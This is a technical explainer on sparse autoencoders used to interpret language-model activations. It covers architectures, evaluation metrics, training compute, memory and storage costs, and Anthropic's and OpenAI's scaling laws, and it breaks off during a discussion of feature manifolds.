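# Small sparse autoencoder experiments: what limited compute rules out and how far the results generalise

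## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what makes a run small?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Researchers train it on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. It spread after 2023, when a team at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a very small language model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since trained SAEs on much larger ones. Most other experiments are still small, with thousands or tens of thousands of hidden units compared with millions in the largest, because wide SAEs and long training runs need a lot of compute. Whether a finding from a small run holds for a large one depends partly on which aspects of the run were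 small.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called the token's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a running sum called the residual stream. Each attention block (which moves information between tokens) and each MLP block (a layer of ordinary neurons) reads the vector for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers reach all later ones. It is the most common place to attach an SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries.

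Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's study of a very small model, reports one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition. In this account, a feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in activation space. Because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time and the interference between them stays low.

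The idea that models are composed of features is still a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether it is true or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An SAE produces a list of directions in either case, so the list doesn't show which is right.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The network under study is the subject model. An SAE takes the subject model's activation vector, turns it into a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild the original from it:

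$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is the activation of one latent. The number $n$ is the SAE's width, also called its dictionary size, and $n/d$ is its expansion factor. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish the SAE's learned units from the subject model's features. Many earlier papers use "feature" for both, which hides the possibility that a latent captures a feature badly or not at all.

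Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is a penalty on active latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with at least $d$ latents could copy its input exactly, and its individual latents would not necessarily mean anything.

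SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations of latents that should fire.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ holds only on average and some tokens can use more latents than others.
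- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, usually with the BatchTopK rule, so that the early latents must reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones. chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, nested widths of 2,048 and 8,192 inside a dictionary of 32,768.

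### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and in a TopK SAE it equals $k$. Many other scores change with L0, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations, recommends comparing methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

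$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Some papers report the fraction alone, as normalised mean squared error or fraction of variance unexplained. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that three SAEs trained on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token. A full-precision run by chanind-goodfire on Gemma 2 2B reached 81.5% with $k=100$. These figures can't be used to rank the SAEs, because the two models' activations are not equally hard to reconstruct.

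Loss recovered measures the effect on the subject model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model continue, and records its next-token loss $H^*$. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss of the untouched model and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activations, the score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their largest SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the baseline by reporting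 the increase in loss directly.

A dead latent is one that has not fired over a long sample, usually 10 million tokens. It takes up memory and computation but contributes nothing. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that about 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. As a result, the GPT-4 SAE had about 15 million working latents and the largest Claude SAE had about 12 million, although the Claude SAE was twice as wide.

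Researchers mostly use automated interpretability scoring to assess whether a person can make sense of a latent, which none of these numbers measures. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which passages in a new mix activate the latent and which are random. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

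The method has known weaknesses. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier version of the method gave a good score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". They expect such errors to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found that rarely active latents tend to score higher than frequently active ones, so a difference in scores between two SAEs may partly reflect how often their latents fire.

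A low training loss is also weak evidence that an SAE is interpretable. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Practical SAEs are far from that limit, but as they get wider, general latents split into more specific ones (feature splitting) or stop firing where a specific latent has taken over their role (feature absorption).

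### Five axes of size

A run is the training of one SAE. It can be small because the subject model is small, the SAE has few latents, or the SAE is trained on few tokens. The number of training tokens is the number of token activations shown to the SAE, including repeats. A study can also be small because it covers few layers or uses few seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes an SAE's initial weights and sometimes the order of its data, so a study with one seed per configuration cannot separate the effect of a method from chance.

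SAEs trained outside the large laboratories typically have between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used 16,384 latents throughout. These smaller runs use from a few hundred million to somewhat over a billion training tokens. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 300 million tokens per SAE in one experiment and 1.5 billion in another.

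At the other end, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens. That is more than three times as many tokens as the 2024 run on GPT-4 used, but the SAE had only about an eighth as many latents. The table compares these runs, and its last column is calculated by simple division.

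| Run | Subject model | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer, 512 MLP neurons | the only one | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion | 16 million to 61,000 |
| chanind-goodfire, a typical small run | Gemma 2 2B | one | 32,768 | 500 million | 15,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, narrowest | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | all | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
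| Lieberum and colleagues, widest | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | three per model | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | one | 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 | not stated | unknown |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | GPT-4 | one | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o base | one | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |

The order of the runs by size depends on the column. The GPT-4 run used eighty times as many tokens in total as the typical small run, but only a sixth as many per latent. The small run and Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs used exactly the same number of tokens per latent. The 2023 experiment studied a model with no other practical use, but it had a longer training run than most academic work since.

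Other runs are more lopsided. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) states a budget of 8.2 billion tokens for the SAEs that EleutherAI released for two tiny models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as Pythia-70M. That SAE covered one layer and was trained on 3 billion activations. A result from a trillion-parameter model doesn't necessarily "hold at scale", because the run may be small on the other four axes.

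Width can mislead in the same way. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained SAEs with 114,688 latents on Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, but used only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of spatial reasoning tasks. The paper reports 300 to 400 batches of 4,096 tokens for each SAE, which implies about four passes over this data. That is 1.2 to 1.6 million training tokens, or 11 to 14 per latent. Explained variance still reached 0.9996 on English prompts for one task, but this probably reflects how similar a few thousand task prompts are more than how the SAE would do on general text. A run by chanind-goodfire was even more extreme. It fitted an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU and trained it for 200 steps, using fewer tokens than there were latents. chanind-goodfire presented the run only as a demonstration that such an SAE can train, and did not measure its quality.

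In a sense, every SAE on a language model may be too narrow. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from a known list of features. It deliberately recommends 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features on the list, because it assumes that real SAEs are always narrower than the unknown number of features in a language model. This assumption is widely shared, but nobody has counted those features. Each run takes little compute because there is no subject model, so *SynthSAEBench* could run five seeds for every setting.

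With a fixed compute budget, training SAEs at more layers leaves less compute for making each one wider. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but trained those with a million latents at only three layers of each model. For the 27B model, they covered three layers at a single width. Templeton and colleagues sensibly chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there, but the best-known large run therefore provides no evidence about the model's other layers.

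When compute is limited, researchers usually cut the number of seeds first. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) trained 131,072 latents at each of sixteen layers, all from seed 0. The 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* cover three subject models, five architectures and six sparsity levels, which leaves one run per combination. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens with one seed each, but used a fifth as many tokens in its experiment with three seeds. A larger budget alone doesn't seem to fix this. McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but released extra seeds only at a few selected layers and for one combination of width and L0.

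## What does a run cost, and which resource runs out first?

A run uses most of its resources to process text through the subject model, which produces activations, and to train the SAE on those activations. Short formulas estimate the resources for both steps well enough for planning, and they also show why one experiment runs out of GPU memory while another fills a disk.

### Arithmetic and memory

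An SAE of width $n$ on activations of dimension $d$ has $nd$ weights in its encoder and $nd$ in its decoder. The biases add only $n+d$ parameters, so the total is about $2nd$.

Multiplying a vector by one of these matrices takes $nd$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2nd$ floating-point operations. Training on one token involves six products of this size:

1. The encoder computes the latents from the activation.
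2. The decoder computes the reconstruction from the latents.
3. The backward pass computes the gradient for the decoder's weights.
4. It carries the error back through the decoder to the latents.
5. It computes the gradient for the encoder's weights.
6. It carries the error back through the encoder to its input, because $b_{\text{dec}}$ also enters there.

That makes $12nd$ operations per training token. Gao and colleagues list the same six products and estimate that software that skips zero latents could cut the operations by up to a factor of six, since only the first product has to stay dense. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts $10nd$ for a plain linear autoencoder because it leaves out the sixth product. An efficient SAE program can avoid most of that product by summing the gradients over a batch before multiplying, so $12nd$ is a slight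 overestimate.

The compute used by the SAE itself therefore grows with width multiplied by training tokens, as Templeton and colleagues also note. With a fixed number of tokens per latent, it grows with the square of the width. Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, for example, had 32 times the width of the typical small run and 32 times the tokens, so each needed about a thousand times as much arithmetic.

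Memory depends on width alone. Nearly everyone trains SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight. With 32-bit numbers, each weight takes 4 bytes, its gradient 4 and the two averages 8 together. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or $32nd$ bytes for the whole SAE.

The subject model needs about 2 operations per token for each parameter it uses. It only has to run as far as the layer where the SAE is attached, and in a mixture-of-experts model only some of the parameters work on any one token. With $P$ for the parameters used, $U$ for the number of unique activations and $N$ for the training tokens, the whole run costs about

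$$2P\,U + 12nd\,N$$

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) splits the cost in the same way. $U$ equals $N$ if every activation is fresh, and is smaller if the researcher stores and replays activations.

### A worked example

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has activations of dimension 4,096. Producing one activation for an SAE at the middle layer uses about half of the model's parameters, or 4 billion, so it takes about 8 billion operations. The table shows the results of the formulas for three SAE widths on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

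| Width | Weights | Training memory | SAE operations per token | Subject model operations per token | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 134 million | 2 GB | 0.8 billion | 8 billion | running the subject model |
| 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 17 GB | 6.4 billion | 8 billion | both networks, about equally |
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 137 GB | 52 billion | 8 billion | memory |

The SAE and the language model use the same amount of arithmetic per token when $n = P/6d$, a width of about 163,000 here. Well below that width, narrowing the SAE saves little. Halving the width from 16,384 to 8,192 cuts the total arithmetic per token by about 5%. Most academic SAEs are in this range, so most of the arithmetic in training one on an 8B model goes to the language model.

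An SAE with a million latents doesn't fit on the GPU without some memory saving, such as lower-precision numbers. In practice the limit is lower, because the subject model takes another 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The GPU also has to hold the pre-activations, which are the values of all $n$ latents before the sparsity rule removes most of them. At a width of 131,072 and 4 bytes per value, the pre-activations take 2 GB for a batch of 4,096 tokens. They would take 69 GB for the batches of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used in most experiments. Gao and colleagues report that pre-activations take up much of the memory, and they split their 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways.

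He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs, on this same model. The SAE and its gradients filled the memory but each training step was fast, while producing activations was slow and needed less memory. The researchers therefore put a full copy of the language model on every GPU and split the SAE across the GPUs.

### Disk space and reading speed

Researchers can generate activations during training and discard them, or generate them once and store them. Storing activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 times as much disk space as storing the text, because a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activation has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each. 1.28 billion of these activations fill 10.5 TB, and the 500 million that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) took from one layer of the same model would fill 4.1 TB. These figures don't depend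 on the width of the SAE, so a researcher with one GPU and a modest SAE may run out of disk space first.

Storing activations saves compute when several SAEs share them. Training six SAEs of width 16,384, each at a different sparsity level, takes about 53 billion operations per token if each run regenerates the activations, but about 13 billion if they are generated once. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They wanted to retrain SAEs and change the sparsity at will, but acknowledge that generating activations during training would be better if the settings were known in advance or the disks were small or slow.

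Reading speed can also limit a run. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 59 MB at 32-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that batch size, this requires reading 1.3 GB per second, which is consistent with their statement that a single SAE on this model needs more than 1 GiB per second. A narrower SAE finishes each step sooner and needs data even faster, so small SAEs are the most likely to be slowed by the disk. Lieberum and colleagues solved this with a set of servers that read each batch once and passed it to many training jobs.

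Academic groups rarely have such a system. He et al. generated activations during training instead of storing them, and could train an SAE on the 8B model with a single A100 GPU. But they had to regenerate the same activations to train an SAE of a second width at the same place in the model.

### The bill for the released suites

Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 PiB of activations. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB for one location in Gemma 2 9B, and 17 PiB for all the layers and locations of the 2B and 9B models together.

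Most of that compute probably went into training the SAEs. Running Gemma 2 9B once over 16 billion tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the formula above, and yields the activations at every layer. Training a single million-latent SAE on those tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{20}$. A large suite therefore differs from a single small run, where running the subject model takes most of the compute.

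For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, up from hundreds of billions. The growth came partly from covering five model sizes and partly from using a kind of dictionary that needs more resources.

### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

An ordinary SAE describes one place in the subject model. To follow a computation through several layers, researchers often use a transcoder, a related model that reads the input of an MLP block and predicts its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace computations in an 18-layer model. Each of its latents reads from one layer but helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a property that persists through the model doesn't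 need a new latent at every layer.

A latent in the first of $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder directions, a latent in the second needs $L-1$, and so on. With $n$ latents per layer, the total number of weights is

$$\underbrace{L\,nd}_{\text{encoders}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{L(L+1)}{2}\,nd}_{\text{decoders}}$$

Separate transcoders for the same layers would have $2L\,nd$ weights in total. Linking them multiplies the number of weights by $(L+3)/4$, and the amount of arithmetic by the same factor unless special software is used. McDougall and colleagues say that the weights and arithmetic grow quadratically with the number of layers, while the amount of input grows linearly.

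In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of dimension 2,048. With 65,536 latents per layer, the transcoder had about 20 billion weights, against 4.3 billion for 16 separate transcoders. Training it with Adam in 32-bit precision would take 326 GB of memory, more than four 80 GB GPUs can hold. The run took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs for only 300 million tokens. The activations for the run came to about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues report compressing them to around 4 TB, but the largest saving they measured (3.6-fold) would leave over 5 TB.

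For larger models, even temporary storage becomes difficult. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes training on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using the input and output of every MLP block for each token. Storing these activations for the full budget of 3.2 billion tokens would have taken about 1.9 petabytes at two bytes per number. The training run instead generated them as needed and kept a buffer of 163,840 tokens.

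Software that skips inactive latents removes much of the extra arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues used it to make this arithmetic grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but they still had to store the decoder weights, which they spread over many devices. They also shortened training by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers together, for all five model sizes, but on only four layers of each model.

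The measured difference can be smaller than the formula suggests. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), training on Gemma 2 2B took 8.2 hours on an A100 for SAEs and 34.4 hours for a cross-layer transcoder. End-to-end SAEs, which learn from the language model's predictions as well as its activations, took 50 hours because each training step also sends gradients back through that model.

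### What researchers cut

With a fixed amount of compute, a wider SAE has to be trained on fewer tokens. Small SAEs are commonly trained on around 500 million tokens as a compromise, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses that number as its full-size reference. Multi-layer dictionaries are often trained on less data. Draye and colleagues trained their transcoder on about 4,600 tokens for each latent in a layer, less than a third of what the typical small SAE run used. Large laboratories cut tokens too. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE until its loss stopped improving.

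An experiment takes more compute than a single run because researchers have to try many settings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of its compute use. One transcoder on one layer took about 3 hours on an H200 GPU, but the runs and sweeps on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Sweeps for another architecture took between 225 and 350 more. Evaluation added over 200 hours, including 75 to store activations for one test. A group with enough compute for one run may therefore have far too little for a fair comparison between two methods.

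Researchers shrink their sweeps to save compute. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend to the large ones, which saves a great deal but assumes that the trend continues. Koriagin and colleagues ran their full grid of widths and token budgets at one layer of one model, then checked other layers and models at a single width. For the other models they also switched to an SAE architecture that needs less compute, so that check changed both the model and the architecture.

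Extra seeds are easy to cut because a missing seed leaves no visible gap in a table of results. Koriagin and colleagues did 96 runs in their main grid, with one seed per setting. Those runs used about 65 billion training tokens, more than the largest SAE on GPT-4 used, although the SAEs in the grid were far narrower. Two more seeds per setting would have added 131 billion tokens.

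## Can the loss of a large dictionary be predicted from small ones?

A laboratory that can afford one SAE with millions of latents usually can't afford to train several and keep the best. Its researchers train many small SAEs instead, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to choose the width and training length of the large run. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Most scaling laws are power laws such as

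$$L(n) = a\,n^{-b} + e$$

Each doubling of the width $n$ multiplies the first term by $2^{-b}$. The constant $e$ is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain however large $n$ became. Some fits omit $e$.

Anthropic and OpenAI published scaling laws for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between April and June 2024. Small runs predict reconstruction error fairly well for SAEs of similar width at the same layer. For SAEs hundreds of times wider, the prediction depends heavily on the error that remains however wide the SAE is, and on how many training tokens the SAE needs. Small runs give little information about either.

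### Best loss for the compute, or loss at convergence

A compute-optimal law, written $L(C)$, gives the lowest loss that any combination of width and training length can reach with compute $C$. To fit it, the researcher trains SAEs of many widths, tracks their losses during training, and keeps the lowest loss at each level of compute, even if the SAE that reached it was still improving. A wide SAE trained briefly can use as much compute as a narrow one trained for longer, so the fit also shows how to divide compute between latents and tokens.

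A convergence law, $L(n)$, gives the loss at each width $n$ once further training barely lowers it. Gao and colleagues describe this loss as a bound on the best reconstruction their training method can achieve at that width, regardless of compute. They recommend stopping practical runs between the compute-optimal point and convergence.

Details of the training procedure affect the compute-optimal law, $L(C)$, more than they affect $L(n)$. Gao and colleagues found that batch size changed $L(C)$ substantially, but SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768-dimensional activations, converged to about the same loss at every batch size if the other settings were right. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also mattered for $L(C)$ but not for $L(n)$. Someone training SAEs with different settings therefore can't simply reuse another group's compute-optimal law.

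### Anthropic's sweeps

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) set out the compute-optimal method. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varying only the number of latents and training steps. The loss was the reconstruction error plus five times the L1 penalty. The team used this loss as a proxy for quality because SAEs with a low loss tended to be useful. They found qualitatively similar trends with other L1 coefficients, but warned that losses with different coefficients aren't comparable.

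In May, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best width and number of steps for each compute budget, loss fell approximately as a power law of compute. The best width and number of steps also grew approximately as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The researchers used the fit to set the number of training steps for their SAE with 34 million latents, and reported that the large SAEs reached lower losses, as the scaling laws had predicted.

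If the best width grows faster than the best number of steps, larger budgets leave fewer training tokens for each latent. For illustration, if width grew as $C^{0.55}$ and steps as $C^{0.45}$, a budget a thousand times larger would halve the tokens per latent. Templeton and colleagues caution that the trend might change above the budgets they tested. They left the units off certain plots, so other groups can reuse the procedure but not the numerical results.

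Even a correct prediction of the loss can be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary will be. Most of the latents in the 34-million-latent SAE were dead, although Anthropic chose its training length using the scaling law. Anthropic's April update also describes cases where training half as many latents for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The two SAEs in each case used the same compute and would have been hard to tell apart by their loss. The team advised researchers to keep inspecting latents directly, because the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and might not hold at sufficient scale.

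### OpenAI's fits on GPT-4

OpenAI published its fits in June 2024. The SAEs were TopK, so the loss is the normalised mean squared error alone. For the compute-optimal law, Gao and colleagues give

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4. A billionth of that compute gives an error of 0.41 and a hundred-thousandth gives 0.24, so ten thousand times more compute removes about two fifths of the error. An SAE that used as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15. The smallest SAEs were off the trend. This is awkward for anyone with a small budget, because a sweep that contains only such SAEs could produce a curve with the wrong slope.

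For SAEs at convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted width and sparsity together:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. The coefficient $-0.042$ makes it fall faster when $k$ is larger, so extra latents help more if more of them can fire at once. The last term is the floor, which depends on $k$ but not on width. With $k=32$ the law simplifies to

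$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

The table shows what the joint law gives at four widths.

| Width | Error at $k=32$ | Share of that error due to the floor | Error at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 42% | 0.393 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 47% | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.356 | 56% | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.299 | 67% | 0.231 |

Increasing the number of latents 512-fold lowers the error from 0.47 to about 0.30. Each doubling removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 71 times as many latents. Raising $k$ can lower the error as much. An SAE with 131,072 latents and $k=128$ has a lower error than one with a million latents and $k=32$, although a person then has four times as many active latents to interpret on each token.

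The bottom row is an extrapolation that nobody has checked. The published plot of the joint law shows widths of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The SAE with 16 million latents never converged, so Gao and colleagues left it out of the series the law describes.

The law also holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activations, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension. On GPT-2 small, the trends bent at $k=512$, where the SAEs had many latents that fired on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens and found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, so an SAE might do worse on long documents than the law predicts.

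The law looks fairly safe for estimating how much a somewhat wider SAE will damage the language model's predictions. When sparsity was fixed and only the width changed, this damage had a clean power-law relationship with reconstruction error, so it can be estimated from the predicted error. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship could fail when they changed $k$ after training.

### Why error across widths isn't a fair comparison

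Gao and colleagues fitted a compute-optimal law for SAEs but call the approach "arguably unprincipled". It was developed for language models, where developers want accurate next-token prediction, so a lower loss is an improvement at any model size. Researchers who train an SAE already have the activations and don't need a copy. They want the latents, and reconstruction error is only indirect evidence of the latents' quality.

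Wider SAEs also have an easier task. For each token, a TopK SAE represents the activation with $k$ latents and a strength for each. With $k=32$, the choice of latents alone can carry at most about 362 bits of information in an SAE with 32,768 latents, and about 650 bits in one with 16.8 million. We would therefore expect some of the wider SAE's lower error even if its latents were no better.

The compute-optimal method chooses between widths by their error, so this advantage could bias it towards wide, briefly trained SAEs. A convergence law avoids that problem because the researcher chooses the width first and then trains until the error settles.

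### The floor

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the loss to have a floor, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. They added a term for it because both kinds of law fitted substantially better when it was included.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with more and less structure, and that the error on the less structured ones falls very slowly as the SAE gets wider. They tested the extreme case by training SAEs on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions and $k=32$. The error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, making an SAE a thousand times wider would remove 83% of the error on the activations but only 24% on the noise. Error from a noise-like component would therefore look almost constant over feasible widths, so the "irreducible" loss may include error that does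 fall, but too slowly for the experiments to detect.

A small sweep may not show the floor. Suppose OpenAI's joint law is exactly right at $k=32$, and a researcher measures errors only at widths of 16,384 and 131,072 latents. A power law without a floor, drawn through both points, has an exponent of 0.092 instead of 0.163. Midway between the two widths on a log scale, it differs from the true curve by less than 0.002, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. At 16.8 million latents, it predicts an error of 0.27 instead of 0.30, and at a billion latents it predicts 0.18 instead of 0.25.

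OpenAI's fits give different values for the loss floor. The compute-optimal law gives 0.09, while the joint law gives between 0.16 and 0.20 for the values of $k$ in the published plot, from 32 to 512. With unlimited compute, the best SAE would be very wide and fully trained, so both laws ought to approach the same floor for a given $k$. The gap suggests that the fitted floors describe the bend in the data better than any real limit.

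### Tokens to convergence

A convergence law is only useful if the researcher can train the SAE to convergence, so they also need to extrapolate how many tokens that takes. Gao and colleagues found that the number grew approximately as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE with 16.8 million latents has 512 times as many latents as one with 32,768 but needs 58 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per latent falls by a factor of about nine.

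Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue forever. Ignoring the auxiliary loss for dead latents, each token updates the decoder directions of only $k$ latents in a TopK SAE, so the average latent learns from $k/n$ of the training tokens. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than $n$, the number of updates per latent shrinks towards zero as the SAE gets wider, and a latent with almost no updates can't learn a useful direction. The exponent therefore has to rise to nearly 1 at some width. It can stay very slightly below 1 because their initialisation is already optimal in the limit of infinite width, but they expect this to make little difference at realistic sizes.

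Nobody knows at what width the exponent changes. If tokens had to grow in proportion to width over the whole range from 32,768 to 16.8 million, the large SAE would need nine times the tokens and compute given by the fitted rule. A compute budget based on that rule would then run out before the error fell to the predicted value.

The exponents are also uncertain. Gao and colleagues describe their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens needed to converge depends on the learning rate. In one of their sweeps, SAEs of the same width took from 2.0 to 7.9 billion tokens to converge.

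### Feature manifolds

Loss can keep falling smoothly even if most of the extra latents don't capture new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this could happen, with a model adapted from earlier work on the scaling of neural networks. They treat an SAE as a fixed stock of $n$ latents that training divides among the features in the activations. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and gets $m_i$ latents, the best division minimises

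$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i m_i = n$$

where $L_i(m_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$.

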